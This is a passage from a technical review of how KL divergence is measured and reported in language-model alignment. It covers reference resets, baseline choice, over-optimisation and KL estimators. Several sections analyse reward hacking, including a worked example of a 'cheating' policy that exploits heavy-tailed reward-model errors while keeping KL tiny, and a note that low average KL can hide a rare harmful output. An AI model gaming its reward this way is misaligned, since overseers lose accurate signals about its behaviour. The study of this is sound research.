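DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses along with rejected ones, which shifts probability to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Updating the reference during training is an attempt to fix this known problem. The hypothesis is that the loss becomes too flat for training to reverse the shift, and that a new reference restores the curvature. On Reddit summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, updating the reference improved win rates, as judged by GPT-4, by 8.4% for DPO and 14.3% for IPO.

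Ackermann and colleagues saw much less benefit from TR-DPO on the same task with other models. It scored slightly below DPO on both Pythia models (66.6% versus 68.0% on the larger one) and slightly above it on both Qwen models. They speculate that resets do little for DPO because it has no reward model with narrow peaks to avoid.

With soft updates, the reference can follow the policy very closely. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results for the 2.8-billion-parameter model with α between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.6, the policies blended into the reference are on average less than one step old, so the loss compares the policy with something close to itself.

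Other methods use averaged weights too. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) anchors its KL term to an exponential moving average of the policy, which counts recent versions most heavily. WARP, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, also penalises KL from a moving average, then merges several trained policies and moves the result partway back towards the starting weights. Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, resets the policy instead of the reference. It periodically replaces the policy with a moving average of its recent weights, then restarts that average from the initial model.

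### Moving the reference without moving the baseline

TR-DPO, WARP and Elastic Reset move the reference, the policy or both during training, but their published comparisons still use KL from a fixed model. Gorbatovski and colleagues measure it from the original SFT policy and find that TR-DPO's responses get higher quality ratings than DPO's at the same KL. WARP's reward–KL plots also use KL from the SFT model, and Elastic Reset's use KL from the initial model.

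Ackermann and colleagues provide the clearest case, because their main argument depends on the fixed baseline. They trained policies against a reference that moved every 200 steps, but plotted gold reward against KL from the initial model. This let them show that resets achieved higher gold reward than every fixed penalty weight at the same KL. If they had measured KL from the latest reference, it would have returned to zero every 200 steps in the runs with resets while accumulating in the others, and the plot would have favoured resets even if resetting did nothing useful.

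The evidence for moving the reference during training is fairly good, at least for long runs and for some summarisation models. It gives little support for moving the reporting baseline, because resetting the reference improves the training process, while readers want to know how far the finished model is from the starting model.

KL from the current reference is useful during a training run. It shows how strongly the penalty is constraining the policy, and a sudden jump in it was one of the warning signs in *Scaling Up RL*. It also helps developers judge when to distrust a reward model they have refitted on the latest reference's responses. A team that publishes a plot of this KL should mark the reference resets, since each one returns the KL to zero.

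When reported as a total, however, KL from the current reference depends on when the reference was last reset. After round 4 in the summarisation example, the policy is 0.04 nats from its current reference. Another reset would make that zero without changing the policy, which would still be 1.27 nats from the SFT model. With TR-DPO's soft update at α = 0.6, the figure would probably stay near zero throughout training, however far the policy moved from the SFT model.

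## The case against comparing methods by KL

The arguments for each baseline so far assume that KL values are comparable between methods that share a reference model. Gao and colleagues rejected this assumption based on the same experiments that provide the best evidence for measuring KL from a fixed starting point.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach a given gold reward. It also reached a much higher KL before over-optimisation began.

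Best-of-n and RL increase KL from the starting model in different ways. Best-of-n only picks among responses sampled from the starting model, so its KL grows roughly with log n. In RL, each update builds on the one before. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long would end with about four times the KL.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward made RL and best-of-n look much more alike. RL began with a wider gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n did, but peaked at a higher gold reward. A comparison at a small fixed KL would have favoured best-of-n, even though RL eventually produced the better policy.

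Comparing runs by KL can mislead even when both use RL. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold reward. On a chart of proxy reward against KL, training with the penalty would look like the better method.

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL gives clean trends for any one method, but that researchers shouldn't use it to compare how much optimisation different algorithms have applied. They argued that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without any gain, and that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while barely raising KL.

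### What the KL is spent on

An identity that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use in one of their proofs makes the point about wasted KL exact. Let π_r be the distribution of reward scores that a policy earns on a prompt, and let π(·|s) be the distribution of its responses that score s. Then

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π_r‖π_ref,r) + E_{s∼π_r}[ KL(π(·|s)‖π_ref(·|s)) ]

The first term is the KL between the two models' reward scores. The second is the KL between their responses at each score, so it measures only changes that don't affect the score.

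Suppose the SFT summariser opens half its careful summaries with "In short" and half with "Briefly", and does the same with its sloppy ones. Two methods both raise the probability of a careful summary from 0.20 to 0.50. One doesn't change the openings and ends 0.223 nats from the SFT model. The other also learns to write "In short" every time, which adds log 2 = 0.693 nats, for a total of 0.916. Both get the same reward, but the second seems to need about four times as much KL to get it.

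Conversely, a harmful change in behavior can produce a small KL. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like its reference on 9,999 prompts in 10,000, and on the remaining prompt always writes the same response, which has a probability of one in a million under the reference. The average KL over prompts is only 0.0014 nats, even if that response reveals a password.

A different baseline wouldn't solve either problem. Measuring from the pretrained model would usually make the second term larger, because it would include all the format and style learned during SFT.

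### When reward errors have heavy tails

The main result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* is an extreme case of the small-change problem. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask what happens when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a familiar example.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, policies exist with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL from that model. If the true reward is light-tailed, it can't rise much at such a small KL, so almost all of the gain in proxy reward is error.

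The summariser shows how this works. The true reward is 1 for a careful summary and 0 for a sloppy one, so the SFT model averages 0.20. Now suppose the reward model has a flaw that gives some garbled, worthless responses enormous scores. For large t, the SFT model writes a response scoring above t with probability 1/t³, and the average score among those responses is 1.5t. Consider a policy that writes them with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the SFT model:

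| Threshold t | Probability under the SFT model | Probability under the policy | Gain in proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 0.180 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.198 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.200 | 0.02 |

The gain in proxy reward stays the same while the KL shrinks towards zero. Raising the policy's probability in the last row to 1% increases the gain to 150, with a KL of 0.22 nats. The honest policy that writes the careful summary half the time has the same KL and gains 0.30. On a chart of proxy reward against KL, the cheating policy's gain would be 500 times the honest policy's, although its true reward is slightly below the SFT model's.

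The cheat adds little to the KL because KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. The policy writes garbled responses ten billion times as often as the SFT model does, but the natural logarithm of ten billion is about 23, and only one of the policy's responses in a hundred is garbled, so these responses contribute about 0.23 nats.

Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous because a limit on KL then also limits the gain in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(r/β), and with independent errors this weight splits into one factor for the error and one for the true reward.

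Real reward models may well avoid this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually high. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have diverged from Llama by 13.35 nats and gained only about 0.026 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the space, so higher-scoring sequences may exist.

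The choice of reference might affect the tails of the reward distribution. When Starling scored random tokens instead of Llama's responses, the evidence was ambiguous, and one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. A reference model that writes more strange text could expose more of a reward model's extreme errors.

The theorem doesn't show that training would find the cheating policies either. They are one family of high-scoring policies among many, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow. The theorem also can't explain over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments if their reward models were light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in those experiments depended on the true reward. They give an example in which errors average zero but affect only mediocre responses. Selecting for very high proxy scores then picks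 mediocre responses whose errors raised their scores.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence. At order 2, this is the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas KL is the average of that ratio's logarithm. In the example, the honest and cheating policies have the same KL from the SFT model, but their order-2 Rényi divergences from it are 0.45 and 18.4.

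They tested the idea by training an SFT version of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using a small proxy reward model and a larger one as the gold standard. To give the proxy reward heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which stretches the extremes but preserves the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, gold reward generally rose and levelled off.

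Zhang and colleagues describe this as a stress test, since common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They saw a similar contrast when they trained a policy to attack an unmodified reward model with meaningless token sequences. But every run used a penalty weight of 1, and a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty.

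### Methods with no reward model

DPO-type methods make KL harder to replace, because they have no separate proxy reward to plot. In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested whether they still over-optimise. It used three of these methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

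Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew, much as gold reward does in RL. When the KL constraint was loose, win rates often peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. The largest model trained with IPO was an exception and declined little or not at all. Gao and colleagues' formula for RL fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as their formula.

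These trends are clean within each method, as Gao and colleagues would have expected. The same experiments also show why a nat of KL may not represent the same change in two models. The log-ratio between policy and reference depended more on response length in the weaker models, so more of their KL probably came from changes in length.

The obvious substitutes for a proxy reward didn't predict win rate well. A DPO-type policy implies a reward through its log-ratio with the reference model, but neither the accuracy of that reward on preference pairs nor the training loss had much relation to win rate.

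Later work has mostly tried to fix the decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses importance sampling, which reweights data from one distribution to represent another. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists other approaches, including alternatives to KL, losses that focus on selected tokens, and corrections for length. Some of these make it harder to compare methods at equal KL, because a method built to limit another divergence isn't designed to keep KL low.

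### Training without a KL penalty

Much of the field no longer penalises KL during reasoning training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes leaving out the KL term as common practice. It omits the term to allow less restricted updates, and reports that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide how long to reason and sets β to zero throughout. Its starting model rarely answers quickly or stops reasoning early, so a penalty for diverging from it would discourage the behaviour training is meant to teach.

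For *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics reasoning, the policy and a reference model together didn't fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. Lambert and colleagues tested a small KL penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has no KL penalty.

Two papers offer contrary evidence, though it concerns a different KL. *Target Policy Optimization* removed the penalty on KL from the snapshot that generated the samples in its GRPO comparison runs on tasks that give a reward only at the end, and errors then grew over training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, found KL between successive policies useful as a warning sign. They trained with DAPO, which has no penalty towards a reference,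 and this KL was higher in two set-ups whose reward collapsed than in a stable one.

A team can still report KL from the starting checkpoint. KL was logged in the public OLMo 2 run that Lambert shows, even though β was 0. A team without enough memory for two models can save the finished policy's responses and their log-probabilities, unload the policy, and score the same responses with the starting checkpoint.

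When a program checks the answers, which makes the reward harder to exploit, that figure matters mainly as a warning of lost abilities.

### Other choices for the horizontal axis

**Proxy reward** is the alternative that Gao and colleagues suggest, since it is the quantity that training directly raises. A simple model shows why it might put different methods on one curve. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. For any method that selects responses by proxy score alone, the expected gain in gold reward is then

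gain in gold = gain in proxy × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, gold reward rises half as much as proxy reward, whichever method is used. But this model implies that gold reward never falls as proxy reward rises, and in the experiments it did fall.

One of their examples shows how a proxy score can go wrong. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of ten responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

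Proxy scores also have no common scale, so Gao and colleagues had to shift and rescale each reward model's scores before comparing them. Equal proxy reward doesn't guarantee equal quality either. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking*, runs with and without reference resets reached similar proxy rewards but different gold rewards. Heavy tails are an even worse problem for proxy reward than for KL, because the cheating summariser would appear on the chart as the most optimised policy.

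Capability benchmarks measure lost abilities directly, whereas KL is only indirect evidence of them. They also work for models that weren't trained from the same starting model. But each benchmark tests only some abilities. The Qwen model fine-tuned on news, for example, lost far more on following instructions than on graduate-level science, so the apparent damage from training depended on the benchmark. Developers can also train on material that resembles a benchmark, which would hide losses elsewhere.

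**Compute** has a natural unit and can be measured for every method, but best-of-n and RL use it at different times. Suppose an RL run takes as much compute as generating ten million responses. Best-of-1,000 needs no policy training but generates 1,000 responses for every prompt, so it exceeds the RL run's compute after about 10,000 prompts. Which method uses less compute therefore depends on how many prompts the system will serve. Compute also doesn't measure whether the model has changed in unwanted ways.

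### Reading KL as distance

Gao and colleagues argue against using KL to measure how hard a method has optimised. Their argument does not rule out using KL to measure how far a policy has moved, in the field's loose sense of distance. On that reading, RL's high KL shows that RL moves the policy a long way.

The identity that splits KL into two terms supports this reply. Best-of-n selects by score alone, so its responses at any given score follow the same distribution as the starting model's, and the second term is zero. The same is true of the optimal policy for a KL penalty. An RL policy that uses more KL to reach the same reward has changed its responses in ways that don't affect the reward, shifted its scores with more KL than necessary, or both. The same explanation applies to the gap that Monteiro Paes and colleagues found between trained policies and the theoretical frontier.

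Aouad and colleagues treat KL as optimisation pressure, which is reasonable in their setting. Their law for the highest gold reward fitted about equally well for best-of-n and for a sampled approximation of the optimal policy. But both methods only reweight one fixed model's responses by proxy score, so neither can add KL through changes the reward ignores. The agreement doesn't extend to RL, where updates to shared weights can change anything about a response.

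Suppose best-of-n reaches some gold reward at a KL of 5 nats and an RL run reaches the same gold reward at 30 nats, both starting from the same SFT model. The RL policy is much further from the SFT model for the same reward, but it doesn't follow that the RL run has optimised six times as hard or is closer to over-optimisation. Benchmarks are needed to tell whether the extra distance is a harmless change of style or a lost ability.

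The reply is weaker when the KL is small. The cheating summariser was only 0.22 nats from its starting model. Because KL is an average, a low figure can reassure readers about typical responses, but it is weak evidence about the rarest ones, where a flawed reward model can do the most damage.

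## How a shifted baseline distorts reward at fixed KL

The choice of baseline matters because it can change how competing methods rank. Two runs that end at the same policy can appear far apart on a reward–KL chart if their KL is measured from different baselines. Two runs from one SFT model can also switch order when KL is measured from the pretrained model instead of the SFT model.

### What a later baseline leaves out

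Let π₀ be an early checkpoint, π₁ a later one trained from it, and π₂ the finished policy. KL(π₂‖π₀) is the average of log π₂ − log π₀ over π₂'s responses. Subtracting and adding log π₁ inside that average splits it into two parts:

KL(π₂‖π₀) = KL(π₂‖π₁) + E_{y∼π₂}[ log π₁(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ]

A paper that measures KL from π₁ reports only the first part. It omits the second, which is the average amount by which the earlier stage raised the log-probability of responses sampled from the finished policy.

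This omitted term can be negative, unlike a KL, because it averages over a third model's responses. If the second stage changes nothing, π₂ equals π₁ and the term is KL(π₁‖π₀), which is at least zero. If the second stage undoes the first, π₂ equals π₀ and the term is −KL(π₀‖π₁), which is at most zero. Otherwise, the sign depends on whether the finished policy mostly produces responses that the first stage made more or less likely.

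In the two-response example, where the chance of a careful summary rises from 5% to 20% to 50%, the omitted term is +0.607 nats. For the broken method that never writes the careful summary, it is −0.172 nats.

### One policy, two KL figures

The effect is easy to calculate in an idealised model where rewards under π₀ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying each response's probability by exp(t·r) and rescaling gives the optimal policy for a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Its rewards are still normal with variance 1, but their mean is t, and its KL from π₀ is t²/2. The KL between two such policies with mean rewards a and b is (a − b)²/2. Real rewards are only roughly normal and real training is messier, so the numbers below illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of the effect.

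Run B starts from π₀ and ends at a mean reward of 2, so its reported KL is 2 nats. Run A starts from a checkpoint that earlier training had already brought to a mean reward of 1. It also ends at 2, but its reported KL is 0.5 nats. The two final policies give every response the same probability, yet on a chart that measures KL from each run's own starting point, Run A seems to need a quarter of the KL to reach the same reward.

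Run A's point on that chart would also be impossible if KL were measured from π₀, because the square-root law limits a policy 0.5 nats from π₀ to a mean reward of at most 1. The difference comes from the term omitted from the decomposition. The earlier stage changed each response's log-probability by r − 0.5, and the final policy's average reward is 2, so that term is 1.5 nats.

A shifted baseline can make a worse method look better. Suppose Run A's algorithm also makes pointless wording changes that add another nat of KL. Its reported KL is now 1.5 nats, so it still seems to beat Run B, whose reported KL is 2. Measured from π₀, however, Run A's KL is 3 nats and Run B's is 2.

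The KL at which over-optimisation begins also depends on the baseline. Suppose the gold reward peaks when the mean proxy reward reaches 4. The policy at that peak is 8 nats from π₀ but only 4.5 nats from Run A's starting point. The same recommended stopping point could therefore be reported as 8 nats in one paper and 4.5 nats in another.

### When runs from one SFT model swap places

Runs A and B had different starting points. If two runs share an SFT model, they start at the same KL whether a researcher measures both from that model or both from the pretrained model. Depending on what SFT did, the choice of baseline can still change which run has the higher reward at a fixed KL.

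If SFT only tilted the pretrained model towards the same reward function used to score the policies, moving the baseline from the SFT model back to the pretrained model can't change which of two policies with equal expected reward has the lower KL. The term that the SFT baseline omits then depends only on a policy's expected reward, so the move adds the same number of nats to both.

SFT usually changes a good deal else. To represent this, give each response a style score that is independent of its reward and also has mean 0 and variance 1 under the pretrained model. SFT raises the mean style score to 2 and leaves the mean reward at 0. Two methods then raise the mean reward to 2. Method P keeps the SFT model's style, while Method Q lets it slip halfway back:

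| Method | Mean reward | Mean style score | KL from SFT model (nats) | KL from pretrained model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

P is the better method under one baseline and Q under the other, and both calculations are correct. Losing the style that SFT taught counts in Q's favor under the pretrained baseline, even if the developers wanted that style.

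The gap between baselines can be especially large when one of them has lost rare responses. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, tends to drop the larger model's rarer behaviours. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, criticise most alignment research for taking the reference model as given. In a toy experiment and with small language models, they got better results by aligning first and distilling afterwards than by distilling first and using the distilled model as the starting point and reference for alignment.

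Their concern is training, where the KL penalty discourages a policy from recovering what distillation dropped, but what distillation drops also affects reported KL. Suppose the large model gives a useful response 1% of the time and the distilled model gives it once in a million. If a policy gives that response half the time and keeps the reference's proportions among all other responses, its KL is 1.6 nats when the reference is the large model and 6.2 nats when it is the distilled one.

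### Why the stages don't add up

In the Gaussian model, adding up the KL of each training stage underestimates the total KL from the starting policy. Four stages that each raise the mean reward by 0.5 have a KL of 0.125 nats each, which sums to 0.5 nats, but the final policy has a mean reward of 2 and is 2 nats from the start. In general, the KLs of k equal steps of size t sum to k·t²/2, while the true KL is k²·t²/2, so the sum is too small by a factor of k.

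The sum of the stages' KLs can also be too large. If one stage raises the mean reward by 1 and the next lowers it by 1, each stage has a KL of 0.5 nats from its own starting point, but the model is back where it began, so its KL from the original model is zero. Adding works only when the stages change unrelated things, as SFT and Method P did, where 2 nats for style and 2 for reward add up to 4.

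The same pattern holds for any small change to a model's weights. *EMA Policy Gradient* gives the standard approximation: a change δ produces a KL of about δᵀFδ/2, where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each weight. For two successive steps δ₁ and δ₂, the total is

KL ≈ δ₁ᵀFδ₁/2 + δ₂ᵀFδ₂/2 + δ₁ᵀFδ₂

The first two terms are the KLs of the individual steps. The third is positive when the steps push the policy's probabilities in similar directions and negative when they push them in opposite directions.

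In their estimate for repeated rounds of RLHF, Gao and colleagues added the square roots of the KLs instead, to match how KL had grown in their RL runs. In the Gaussian model, this is exact if every stage moves in the same direction and too high otherwise. In other cases it can be too low. In the two-response example, the pretrained-to-SFT and SFT-to-final KLs sum to 0.36 nats. Adding their square roots and squaring the result gives 0.72, which is still below the true figure of 0.83.

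*BOND* (2024) supplies an exact case that doesn't need normally distributed rewards. Take a policy that already returns the best of n responses, draw n responses from it and keep the best. The result is the best of n² responses from the original model. If no two responses tie, the usual bound on best-of-n's KL, log n − (n − 1)/n, is exact and gives these figures for repeated rounds of best-of-2:

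| Rounds | Equivalent to | KL of the latest round (nats) | Sum over rounds (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Best-of-4 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 3 | Best-of-8 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| 4 | Best-of-16 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 1.84 |

The BOND method trains a policy to imitate best-of-n, so that it gets the benefit without drawing n responses at run time. In the iterative version, the policy imitates the best of two or four responses from an anchor model, and the current policy becomes the new anchor every 1,000 steps. On a summarisation task, the experimenters plotted the reward ranking of the policy's responses against KL from the original SFT model. The iterative runs had essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL as single-round runs that imitated best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16. If the experimenters had measured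 KL from the latest anchor instead, the iterative runs would probably have seemed much more efficient.

Measuring KL from the fixed baseline, the original SFT model, also revealed a difference between two versions of the method. On the seven-billion-parameter Gemma model, one version moved the anchor every 50 steps and the other moved it a little at every step. Reward rose equally fast in both, but KL was significantly lower with the gradual anchor.

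### Tülu 3 from two starting points

A published experiment closely resembles Runs A and B. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) ran RL on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They started some runs from a DPO model made partway through the project, and others from the weaker SFT model they had trained it from. They used PPO with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and tried four KL penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1. Each run lasted about 100,000 episodes, or roughly 13 passes over the 7,473 training problems.

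Runs from both starting points reached the same level of reward on the training problems. At the same penalty weight, the runs from the SFT model ended at a larger KL, with KL measured from each run's own starting model. Lambert and colleagues say this makes sense because the SFT model was further from being good at GSM8K.

A calculation supports that explanation. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, the nearest policy that always answers correctly is log(1/p) nats away. A model that is right 80% of the time therefore has to move only 0.22 nats, compared with 0.51 nats for one that is right 60% of the time.

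The experiment therefore shows that KL from a run's own start depends heavily on how good the start is. It doesn't show that going through DPO achieves good maths performance with less KL from the SFT model. For the runs that started from the DPO model, KL from the SFT model would include an extra term for the DPO stage, which the published comparison doesn't include. DPO trained the model on general preferences, so it may have changed the wording of maths answers in ways that RL then left alone. In that case, these runs could have a higher KL from the SFT model than the runs that skipped DPO. If DPO changed little on maths prompts, their KL could still be lower.

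The parallel with Runs A and B is also imperfect because policies with equal training reward could still differ. Starting from the stronger model usually led to better scores on the test problems, which is a reason to prefer the DPO start for test performance, whatever its KL.

In other GSM8K runs, all starting from the DPO model, Lambert and colleagues found that average scores across their benchmarks typically fell as KL from that model grew. A developer starting from the SFT model shouldn't set their KL limit at the value where those scores began to fall, because that value excludes whatever DPO had already changed.

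The missing measurement can be made for the finished Tülu 3 models. The developers released the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints at three sizes, so anyone with enough hardware can sample responses from the final model and score them with the earlier ones.

A brief search found no paper that plots the same alignment runs against KL from two baselines. The examples above show that changing the baseline can change a ranking, but how often it would change published rankings is unknown.

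### Reward that starts from zero in every run

The reward axis can shift as well. Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average reward to zero, which is harmless when every run on the chart starts from the same policy. When the starting policies differ, this hides the fact that some runs began with higher reward.

In the Gaussian model, there are four ways to plot the two runs that ended at the same policy:

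| Reward measured from | KL measured from | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | π₀ | 2 at 2 nats | 2 at 2 nats |
| π₀ | Own start | 2 at 0.5 nats | 2 at 2 nats |
| Own start | π₀ | 1 at 2 nats | 2 at 2 nats |
| Own start | Own start | 1 at 0.5 nats | 2 at 2 nats |

The two identical policies are at the same point only in the first row. Run A looks far more efficient than Run B in the second row and half as good in the third.

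The last row is the most tempting to accept, because it treats both axes alike and both points lie on the same square-root curve. From it, a reader could correctly conclude that the two training runs were equally efficient steps, but could also wrongly conclude that Run B produced a model with twice the reward.

Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes and published the results with and without subtracting each policy's starting reward. The larger policy performs better overall without the subtraction, but the smaller policy has the higher peak when every run starts from zero. The unadjusted chart is useful for choosing a model, and the adjusted one for studying what optimisation adds.

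Win rates can include the same adjustment, though it doesn't appear as a shift in the scores. Mudgal and colleagues report how often each aligned policy beats the model it started from. This comparison is fair in their main experiments because all the methods share a starting model. In the Gaussian model, Runs A and B end at the same policy, which beats π₀ 92% of the time but beats Run A's starting point only 76% of the time. If each run were compared with its own starting model, this one policy would have two win rates. Comparing every policy with a fixed set of responses avoids this, and Ackermann and colleagues used one such set for each dataset when they tested reference resets.

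### Best-of-n on a model that is already tuned

Many systems apply best-of-n to an already tuned model. The best-of-n KL formula gives only the KL that selection adds relative to that tuned model. A researcher who uses it as the total KL has moved the baseline from the original model to the tuned one.

Suppose tuning has raised the mean reward from 0 to 2 in the Gaussian model, at a cost of 2 nats, and best-of-16 then raises it to 3.77. There are three candidates for the KL of the combined system:

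| What the figure counts | KL (nats) | Highest mean reward possible at that KL |
|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 1.84 | 1.92 |
| Tuning plus selection, added | 3.84 | 2.77 |
| Combined policy measured from π₀ | 7.37 | 3.84 |

The system's reward of 3.77 exceeds the mathematical limit in the first two rows but not the last, which is a sign that the KL figure in those two rows is wrong.

Mudgal and colleagues got their figure of about 5 nats for decoding on top of a DPO model by adding the KL of the two steps. If the reward were normally distributed and both steps only tilted the distribution towards higher reward, two steps of 2.5 nats each would give a total KL of 10 nats. The true figure may be well below 10, but even a moderate increase over 5 could remove the combined method's narrow lead over decoding alone.

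The combination also needs fewer candidates, an advantage that doesn't depend on how KL is counted. Decoding from the DPO model reached about the same win rate with 8 candidates at a time as decoding without it did with 32.

KL can be added across successive parts of a single response because each part is compared with the same reference model, so the log-ratios add. For example, Mudgal and colleagues' decoder writes in blocks of tokens, choosing the best of several candidates for each block, and their bound on its KL is the best-of-n formula multiplied by the number of blocks. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) also predicts that the KL of this kind of decoding grows linearly with the number of blocks. KL can't be added across training stages in the same way, because the reference model changes from one stage to the next.

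A reader can just as easily make the opposite omission, counting the KL from tuning but leaving out the KL from selection. *InfAlign* (2024) tunes models to do well once best-of-n is applied. It compares methods by win rate under best-of-32, and separately plots reward against KL for the tuned models without selection. Each comparison is sound by itself, but a reader who paired the best-of-32 win rates with the KL values from the other chart would leave out the KL added by selection, which is up to 2.5 nats measured from the tuned model and possibly much more measured from the original one.

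## Measurement choices that change the KL figure

Two papers can measure KL from the same SFT checkpoint and still report figures that aren't comparable. The baseline determines only the reference model. Authors also choose the KL direction, estimator, unit, sampling settings and prompts, and each choice can change the result.

To see the size of several of these effects, suppose a policy gives its two possible responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5.

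### Direction

In this example, KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.368 nats and KL(π_ref‖π) is 0.511.

The gap widens when a policy almost stops giving one of the responses. If the policy's probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.69 nats and KL(π_ref‖π) is 2.76 nats. In this example, KL(π‖π_ref) cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, while KL(π_ref‖π) has no upper limit.

Most alignment papers report KL(π‖π_ref). *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) calls this "reverse KL", the usual name, and calls the other direction "forward KL". But *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(π_ref‖π). Readers therefore need the formula to know which direction a paper measured.

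### Three estimators

A language model has far too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers draw samples and average an estimate. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators that are now standard. With r = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), they are

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL, so its average is correct. For a single response it can be negative, although KL itself never is. k2 is never negative, but its average is generally wrong.

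k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Averaged over the policy's responses, r is the sum of π · (π_ref/π), which is the sum of the reference's probabilities, or 1. The added term therefore averages zero and leaves the mean correct. And because log r never exceeds r − 1, k3 is never negative.

In the example, the three estimators give:

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common response (r = 0.56) | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
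| Rare response (r = 5) | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Average over the policy's responses | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |
| Standard deviation of one sample | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

k2 is 23% too low here. In one of Schulman's tests, with two normal distributions 0.5 nats apart, it was 25% too high. When the distributions were only 0.005 nats apart, its error was just 0.2%.

k3 is attractive because it can be much less noisy than k1. At a true KL of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true KL, and that of k3 was 1.42 times. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take about 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. At 0.5 nats the advantage was much smaller, with k1 needing 400 samples and k3 needing 290. In the example above, k3 is slightly noisier than k1.

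For models that are further apart, k3 can be very unreliable. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) took a GPT-2 model that wrote film reviews and trained it with DPO to write positive ones. To estimate its KL from the model before DPO, they sampled 4,000 responses for each of 512 prompts. When the estimate used one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

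The noise comes from negative reviews, which the reference often writes and the trained model almost never does. When the trained model does write one, r is enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability. Missing samples would also lower the average. If the sampled responses cover only about half of the reference's probability, k3 comes out 0.48 nats too low.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, also reject the idea that k3 is strictly better than k1, because k3's variance can be infinite when the two models' rare responses differ. Many RL programs compute k3 for each token. The ratios are less extreme for tokens than for whole responses, but a single token can still have a very large r.

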